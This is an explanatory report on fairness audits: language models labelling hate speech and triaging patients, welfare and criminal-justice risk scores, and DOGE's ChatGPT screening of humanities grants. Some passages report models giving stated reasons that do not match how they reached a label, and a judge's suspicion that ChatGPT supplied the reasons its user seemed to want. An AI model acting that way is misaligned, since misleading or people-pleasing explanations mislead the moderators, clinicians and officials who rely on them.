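An annotator who is too strict or too lenient with everyone at least applies the same standard to every group, a property called measurement invariance. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested language models for this property using HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test cases published in 2021 to find weaknesses in hate speech classifiers.

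Many of HateCheck's cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. Wang and Song selected the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This gave them 2,947 sentences. HateCheck labels 325 of the templates as hateful and 96 as not hateful, whichever group is named.

In September 2026 they asked four models to label every HateCheck case "hateful" or "non-hateful" and give a brief reason. All four scored above 0.95 for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a model labels correctly. Most developers would consider that score good enough.

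Wang and Song then calculated each group's excess error. For a template t and a group g, let e(t, g) be 1 if the model gets the sentence wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error for group g is the average, over all the templates, of

e(t, g) − (the sum of e(t, h) for the other six groups h) / 6

Suppose a model labels four hateful templates as follows.

| Template | Sentence about women | Sentences about the other six groups | Difference |
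|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed (1) | none missed (0) | 1.00 |
| B | missed (1) | one missed (1/6) | 0.83 |
| C | caught (0) | three missed (3/6) | −0.50 |
| D | missed (1) | all missed (6/6) | 0.00 |

The differences add up to 1.33, and dividing by four gives an excess error of 0.33, or 33 percentage points. The model missed three of the four sentences about women, but the miss on template D adds nothing because the model failed on that template for every group. Comparing groups within each template prevents a group from looking badly treated merely because its test sentences were harder.

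| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose label depended on the group | Excess misses for women | The same, with a definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points | not reported |

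Hy4's gap of 8.3 points over 325 templates means it missed about 27 more sentences about women than about the average other group. It also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points. MiniMax had the lowest accuracy but the smallest gap, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of its mistakes were unrelated to the group named, such as flagging 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to object to it. A developer who chose the most accurate model would have picked DeepSeek, which had the second-largest gap.

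HateCheck found in 2021 that an earlier kind of classifier missed more abuse of women. Wang and Song conclude that the weakness is structural because it persisted after the technology changed. That is plausible, but two of the four models show little or none of it, so developers can evidently avoid it. All four models come from Chinese companies and were tested on English sentences. The templates are simpler than real posts, so the gap on a social media site could be larger or smaller.

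The comparison also changed the results for harmless sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Within identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Wang and Song describe this as an effect of the benchmark's composition. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs is still a problem for the people who use them, and a design that needs the same sentence for every group can't measure it.

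### "Personal dislike" and the limits of a stated reason

Wang and Song also compared the reasons the models gave. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual". When the sentence was about trans people, Hy4 labelled it hateful and described an aversion to them "as a group".

To count such contrasts, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for set phrases. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught the same sentence about other groups. In 22 of these, it described the hostility to women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 templates and GLM in 4 of 6.

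Ordinary English usage is a partial defence of the models. "That woman" is a common way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait, so swapping the terms may change what a sentence implies as well as whom it names. Sentences about men would have made a closer comparison, but HateCheck has none. The defence also doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed and which is plainly about women in general.

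A stated reason is also weak evidence of what caused a label, because language models can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match the process behind their answer. Wang and Song's prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model that followed this order wrote its reason after its answer. The model may have failed to label the sentence as hate because its training data contained few examples of hostility to women labelled that way, and then produced "personal dislike" to explain its answer. Wang and Song accept this limit and treat the reasons only as the standard the model states. That standard still matters to an institution, because a moderator who reads "personal dislike" may leave the post up.

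To test whether the models simply did not know that hostility to women counts as hate speech, Wang and Song added to the prompt HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The gap for women shrank by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, and both changes could be chance. The definition did not close the gap, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. A reduction of four points, which would remove most of DeepSeek's gap, is within the margin of error.

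The same definition made Hy4 worse at catching hate against immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and the stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. Here there is good evidence that the stated reason was connected to the cause, because the labels changed when the researchers changed the definition.

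### Whose definition of hate speech?

All these error rates count a label as wrong when it differs from HateCheck's label, and HateCheck's definition of hate speech is a value judgment. It covers only abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one, so HateCheck labels "You are human garbage" as not hateful. All four models' labels differed from HateCheck's on the same 26 cases, when chance would have produced about three. Of those 26, 24 were attacks on individuals or on groups the definition doesn't protect. The models seem to use a broader meaning of "hate speech", which many people share.

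How to label statements about immigrants is disputable too. HateCheck counts "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful, but Hy4 labeled it political commentary. A company that wants to allow arguments about immigration might prefer Hy4's label. But the company would have to explain why it removes the same sentence about Muslims or disabled people.

Some institutions deliberately set an uneven standard. Meta, for example, made an exception that allows claims of mental illness based on sexual orientation but not religion. A classifier that applied this policy perfectly would give different labels to sentences that differ only in the group named, so it would fail a test of measurement invariance. Any fault would lie in the policy, and retraining the classifier to pass the test would make it less accurate at applying that policy.

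Excess error is still useful to someone who rejects HateCheck's definition. A model that removes "I can't stand trans people like you" but leaves up the same sentence about women is applying two standards, whether the right policy is to remove both or neither.

### Patients who differ only in their stated identity

Researchers use the same method to test medical advice. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one large study in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

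The models were more likely to recommend a CT or MRI scan for patients with high incomes, and less likely to recommend any further tests for those with low incomes. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. Extra care can also be harmful, because invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral may stay in a patient's file.

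*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case. The older GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Manski's argument for using race in medicine might justify asking a higher-risk group about depression more often. But a recommendation made in 100% of cases doesn't depend on anything else about the patient, so someone with a broken wrist gets the same referral as someone who reports despair.

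### How much of a change is noise?

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some labels would change even if the researchers altered nothing. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) measured this variation as well as the effect of changing a patient's gender. The researchers took 9,346 descriptions of adult patients from a Boston emergency department, made a second version of each with the opposite gender and a matching first name, and asked five models to rate the urgency on the standard five-level scale. The share of pairs in which the rating changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. When Gemini-3-Flash rated identical descriptions twice, only about 0.4% of ratings changed, compared with 11.7% when the gender changed.

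To see who is disadvantaged, we need to know the direction of the rating changes as well as their frequency. Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally, so men and women would receive similar ratings on average, although many patients would get a different rating if only their gender changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as it gave it to the man. A hospital that compared only the averages would notice DeepSeek's problem but not Nemotron's.

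Adding words to a case can introduce error. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on children's emergency cases by adding one phrase, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter". The prompt listed such facts and instructed the models to ignore them, but one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its rating 16% of the time. Larger models and those trained on medical text did not consistently change their ratings less often. The study compared each altered case with a version that had no added phrase, so some ratings may have changed only because the text was longer. Comparing "uninsured" with "commercially insured" would separate the effect of the phrase's meaning from the effect of added length.

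After Aljohani and colleagues trained the same small model further on triage cases, its rate of changes fell to 5.3%. The model became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate or fair. Its training cases included nurses' ratings, and earlier studies had found that such ratings differ by patients' race, language and insurance.

### Would doctors change their advice too?

A model that changes its advice when a case is reworded may still be no worse than the doctors it would assist. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave rewritten cases to ten doctors as well as five models, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual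 doctors did (90.5%). When the description was more emotional, GPT-4o's agreement fell by about ten percentage points.

A rewrite might also have changed the medical facts by accident. To exclude such cases, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. Because these cases were selected for the doctors' consistency, this analysis can't measure how much more consistent doctors are than the models. It does show that the models changed their advice where most doctors saw no reason to. All five models were older, and newer ones may do better.

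In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a test with 60 cases in 16 versions each. Changing the patient's race or gender made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule one out. The best estimate was that the odds of too little urgency were about twice as high for Black patients, with a margin of error from half as high to more than seven times as high.

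ChatGPT Health's explanations did not always match its advice either. In a case of worsening asthma, it identified a sign that the patient was "not ventilating as well" but did not recommend emergency care. A doctor who checked only whether the explanation mentioned the danger would have missed the mistake.

### The same gap from different causes

To look for causes, Young and Matthews changed names and genders separately in the two models that gave women the lower urgency rating more often than men. When only the stated gender changed, DeepSeek still favoured men by about 1.6 to 1, but Gemini showed no preference unless the name changed too. Comparing the models' average ratings would not have revealed that they had the same kind of bias for different reasons.

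Removing the name, age and gender from the descriptions cut the share of Gemini's ratings that changed from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the level of noise, and Gemini agreed only slightly less with the original human ratings. It also eliminated DeepSeek's preference for men, but restoring the patient's age, which a triage nurse needs to know, brought part of that preference back. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the human ratings and made the patient's gender matter more in four of them.

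## Audits of risk scores used in welfare, child protection and criminal justice

When a city or a court uses a risk score, officials read it and decide what to do about a real person, and their decision goes into the records used to train later models. An audit, a structured examination against a stated standard, can follow a score through all these steps. Experiments can show that a model changes its advice when a patient's name changes, but nobody acts on that advice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency's system over five years of real decisions and notes that independent evaluations of working systems are scarce. For instance, researchers studying Germany's employment service used real records but tested models that the service had not deployed.

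### What Smart Check predicted

Officials in Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications the city should investigate. They knew that the Dutch government had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and they wanted to show that a city could use a model fairly. Before using the model on live applications, Amsterdam tested whether it flagged vulnerable groups too often, a test that Rotterdam told journalists it had never run on its own welfare score.

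An investigation burdens even applicants who have done nothing wrong. Investigators can request bank records, summon people to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated.

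The target variable in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was "investigation-worthy", a label that came from 3,400 past investigations by city staff. The label covers more than fraud because the city was looking for applications with major errors, which honest applicants can also make. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

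Smart Check used 15 data points. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, says they covered applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each data point added to a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One enforcement officer then checked the flag, a second investigated, and an employee from another department made the final decision.

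### Choosing which errors to equalise

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, which can be measured in several ways. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of these measures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
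| Share flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have been harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure, so that every group would carry the same burden of needless investigations.

The city's measure can be equal for two groups even when people with nothing to investigate are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if non-Dutch.

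For the first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

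The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. Their errors went in the opposite direction, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

### A repair that did not last

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contained 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff had labelled 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups supplied 50. They would then count the remaining Western applicants less heavily and the remaining non-Western applicants more heavily. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to associate nationality, or anything correlated with it, with suspicion.

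Developers who reweight the records assume that the recorded difference between migrants and other people should not be there. If caseworkers were too suspicious of migrants, reweighting corrects for some of that bias, but the developers are deliberately making the model slightly less accurate if migrants did make more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch.

The repair worked on the old applications, where the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The developers did not try to correct any other gap, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

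The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted it.

Part of the failure came from the threshold for flagging people. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work, so a threshold that suited the training cases would flag far too many people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

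Some of that reversal may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher would mean 146 of 800 women, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the repair was unreliable than that the model had a lasting bias against women. Still, the city had no warning of the reversal from the tests on old files.

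In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Auditing records the journalists could not see

Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, asked for the model's code and documents in early 2023. The city provided them at once, but European data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists believe this was the first time anyone had used such an arrangement.

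Those totals gave the number of right and wrong flags by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, for the model before and after reweighting. They covered the training data, the old applications and the pilot, so the journalists could follow each gap from one stage to the next. From these totals, they found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than non-parents. The city later confirmed that it had not included parenthood in its own bias analysis.

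An audit of this kind depends on the agency's honesty and record-keeping, so it is much more useful when the agency wants to find its mistakes than when it has something to hide. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published report by more than rounding could explain.

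### Better engineering, or a different question?

Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whose bias the city had already measured. "It's a bit like no decision," he told the reporters. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

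Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had "fundamental" flaws that nobody could fix. One of his arguments was that a model can be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The same is true of caseworkers, though, and the list of smaller groups to check has no obvious end.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had a stronger objection. City staff began consulting it in the autumn of 2021 and dropped age and several other variables in response to its comments. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm over all of them was "disproportionate". The council objected to treating every applicant as a possible suspect, which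 a more accurate model would still have done.

De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could use similar records, but its target would be unmet entitlement. Its consequence rule might be to send a letter offering help, so a wrong flag would lead only to an unneeded letter. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts suggests concentrating on preventing fraud instead of detecting it.

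The pilot showed only that one model with a badly chosen threshold failed. A better team might have done better, so the result doesn't settle which view is right. Whether to score every applicant is a political question, and the answer may depend on whom the city asks. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow human decision on benefits and a faster AI decision with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients rejected the AI more often than non-recipients did. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses.

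### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute over such measures began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with court records and counted anyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk.

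| Result after two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone who was rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle two rows. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score.

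The developer, then called Northpointe, reanalysed the same data. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company bases its defence on the last row, which shows that defendants with a higher-risk score had roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups. ProPublica had also found that the scores ranked defendants by risk about equally well within each group.

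*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters misapplied their two-year cutoff, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The first and last rows of the table are therefore too high, but the mistake hardly affects the two error rates that ProPublica emphasised.

### Why a score can't pass both tests

Northpointe's test is a simple form of calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same chance of rearrest, whatever their group. ProPublica's test requires equal error rates across groups. Algebra shows why a score will usually fail one of the two tests.

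Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested, m the share of those people whom the score misses, and v the share of higher-risk labels that turn out right. Out of the whole group, p × (1 − m) are correctly labelled higher risk. For each of them, (1 − v)/v people have the label wrongly. Dividing the wrongly labelled people by the 1 − p who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

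In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people. In both groups, the score labels 60% of those who will be rearrested as higher-risk, and 60% of its higher-risk labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly labelled higher risk | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

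The score misses the same share of rearrested people in both groups, and a high-risk label means the same chance of rearrest in each. The false positive rates differ because the groups' rearrest rates differ. Equalising the false positive rates would mean missing a larger share of rearrested people in one group, or using a high-risk label that means a different chance of rearrest in each. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same rearrest rate or the score makes no mistakes.

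Amsterdam's developers ran into the same problem. After they reweighted the data, the gap in false positives shrank, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. A model can't be perfectly equal on every measure, but a bad one may still have room to improve on several, so the algebra doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

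### The target neither side disputed

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about how to compare errors, but they counted errors against the same target variable. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years because, according to Northpointe's guide, the score predicted a new offence in that period. In a 2009 study, Northpointe had used arrests that led to charges. Neither could observe crimes that never led to an arrest.

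Suppose the courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 300 of the 400 there, but only 200 in the second. Software that predicted exactly who would be arrested would have no false positives or misses in either place, so it would pass both sides' tests. It would still label 30% of those released in the first neighbourhood high risk and 20% in the second, although the same number reoffended in each.

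Arrest records can't show how much of the gap in arrests between Black and white defendants in Broward County came from policing and how much from conduct. A judge who reads "risk of recidivism" on a report may not know that the software estimates the chance of an arrest.

### What the Allegheny score predicts

Risk scores in child protection usually predict a decision by the institution itself. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool uses county records to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. Because removal is used as a proxy for danger, an endangered child who is left at home counts as safe, and a high score for a child removed without good reason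 counts as correct.

Outside critics have objected to both what the score predicts and the records it uses. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, which criticises risk assessment in child welfare generally, notes that in some cases a worker's opinion may explain most of the variation in which children are removed from their homes. Those opinions vary with the race and gender of the worker and the family. Virginia Eubanks argued in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that the county's records mostly describe families who rely on public services, so the score can reflect poverty rather than bad parenting.

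A technical fault in the tool also miscalculated some of its inputs for a time, so staff saw wrong scores. Testing the model on correct inputs would not have revealed this fault. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that, at most score levels, staff chose to investigate Black and white children with the same score at different rates. The study attributes this gap to differences in how often the fault affected each group's cases, and to other circumstances of the reports.

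More recent evidence favours the tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined decisions around the tool's introduction and found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so a replication by outsiders would be welcome. The result also doesn't settle the critics' point about the target, because a smaller gap in removals doesn't show that officials removed the right children.

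### What caseworkers do with a score

A risk score has no effect if the people who read it ignore it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a 20-point risk score, but only after their first discussion.

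When the score matched their own assessment, the teams accepted it. They found middling scores useless. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. When a score differed from their assessment, they usually explained it away, saying that it relied too much on a family's history or did not account for the present report. One team decided not to investigate a neglect report despite a score of 19. A worker reasoned that the boy wasn't malnourished and did get soap, "even if it's small pieces". Her reasoning depended on a judgment about how much care a child is owed, which no score could have made for her team.

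A high score changed only two decisions, and the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions overall. But there were too few cases to rule one out. A score ten points higher could have corresponded to anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts still include details that outcome statistics would miss. Some workers admitted they had not read the training material, and reports that arrived after 5 p.m. sometimes had no score.

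Larger trials elsewhere have found clearer effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps did not detectably widen. In another experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), workers screening 4,681 reported families could consult a score, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Fewer children later needed hospital treatment. This is better evidence than a change in removals, because a hospital visit doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the family.

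The trials compare children whose caseworkers had a score with children whose caseworkers did not. This also partly avoids the circularity of testing a score against removals it influenced.

National data are harder to interpret. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that adopting risk scores in 121 counties reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by around 1%, mainly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. He sees this as evidence against the claim that scores expose minorities to more intervention. *Routinized Deference* uses national records from 2010 to 2023, finds a fall of about 15%, and treats it as a sign that hurried workers rely on the score and investigate less well. The fall alone can't show which interpretation is right. Confirmations are caseworkers' judgments, so fewer of them could mean fewer false accusations or more missed abuse.

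### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Smart Check was trained only on data about people whom officials had already investigated. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is recorded only if an earlier decision allowed someone to observe it. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians described a closely related problem in 1983, when they showed that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients later receive a definitive test.

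An institution's decisions can determine which outcomes it observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial. In police stops, officers find contraband only on the people they search. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) found that officers were more likely to search Black people than white people in similar circumstances, but about equally likely to find contraband on those they searched. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in hiring, lending and financial auditing.

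Such records alone can leave the true error rate very uncertain. Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications, investigates 700 and finds serious errors in 350. Because it hasn't checked the other 9,300, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of them contains a serious error, to 96.5%, if all of them do. The top figure is implausible, but the investigation records don't rule it out.

To narrow the range, analysts often assume that people who were not investigated resemble investigated people with the same recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains how this assumption can fail when the decision maker has information that the model lacks. If two applicants have identical records and a caseworker investigates only the one whose payslip seems forged, the result is weak evidence about the other applicant,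 and collecting more records of the same kind won't fix this.

Random checks would let the city estimate how many errors it misses in the applications it doesn't investigate. If it examined 500 of those 9,300 applications at random and found errors in 10, it could estimate that about 2% of them, or 186, contained errors, which would bring the estimated error rate for all applications to about 5%. But random checks send investigators to people whom nobody suspects. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which must have left far fewer gaps in its records, but Bodaar and his colleagues built Smart Check partly to get away from that kind of policy. In child protection, a check can mean questioning a child about her parents, so a county may reasonably decide to leave some of its error rates unknown.

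## Court records and official inquiries: how agencies used a label

Amsterdam gave journalists the documents on its welfare model when they asked, but other agencies have released theirs only after a judge or a parliament forced them to. Unlike tests of a model, emails and sworn testimony can show who wrote a category, what they wanted it for, and whether anyone checked the output before acting on it. But lawyers and inquiry committees collect material for one dispute, so their records are a poor guide to how the same software behaves elsewhere.

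The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, ended within three days. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created to cut spending, had chosen these grants partly by using ChatGPT. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued.

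The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. The judge ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026) draws on those documents and on depositions (sworn interviews before trial). The plaintiffs selected the evidence in it, although the government admitted several of the central facts. The judge's own account is in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling of 7 May 2026.

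### From "advance" to "relate at all"

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) programmes and grants as far as the law allowed, and to list everyone who had received money "to provide or advance" DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed all awards since January 2021 and rated them high, medium or low for promoting DEI or the other themes in the president's orders. For example, they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high". If staff saw no risk, they wrote "N/A".

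Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "equality". His list had no equivalent words for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these headings were subjective.

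The agency sent its staff's ratings the next day. Fox then took the 1,162 grants marked "N/A" and gave ChatGPT the short description of each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

Each change of wording made the category wider. It is hard to deny that a film about a massacre of Black people relates in some way to diversity, even if it doesn't advance any diversity programme. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and a museum of ornamental metalwork.

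McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's explanation rested only on race, sex or another protected trait. The plaintiffs add that it never marked a project "yes" for concerning white people or another majority group. That claim fits badly with ChatGPT's "yes" for the restoration of a colonial house in Albany, which it explained by saying that the work celebrated Dutch colonial culture. The general pattern is still clear. For example, ChatGPT marked a discussion series about Chinese American veterans "yes" and one for veterans in West Texas "no". The two projects differed in other ways, so the pair is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but ChatGPT's stated reason for the "yes" was that the series recognised Chinese American veterans.

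Fox gave his own definition of DEI only when lawyers questioned him in January 2026. He considered a grant DEI if it focused on a particular minority group, whether defined by ethnicity, culture, gender or religion. Asked why the Colfax film qualified, he said, "It's focused on a singular race." He also kept ChatGPT's "yes" for a metalwork museum's grant, which doesn't meet that definition.

The depositions can't show why ChatGPT answered as it did. McMahon suspects that the repeated question led it to supply the reasons the user seemed to want. That is plausible, but nobody tested it. A researcher could test it by giving a model the same descriptions with a neutral question and a written definition.

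### What each answer led to
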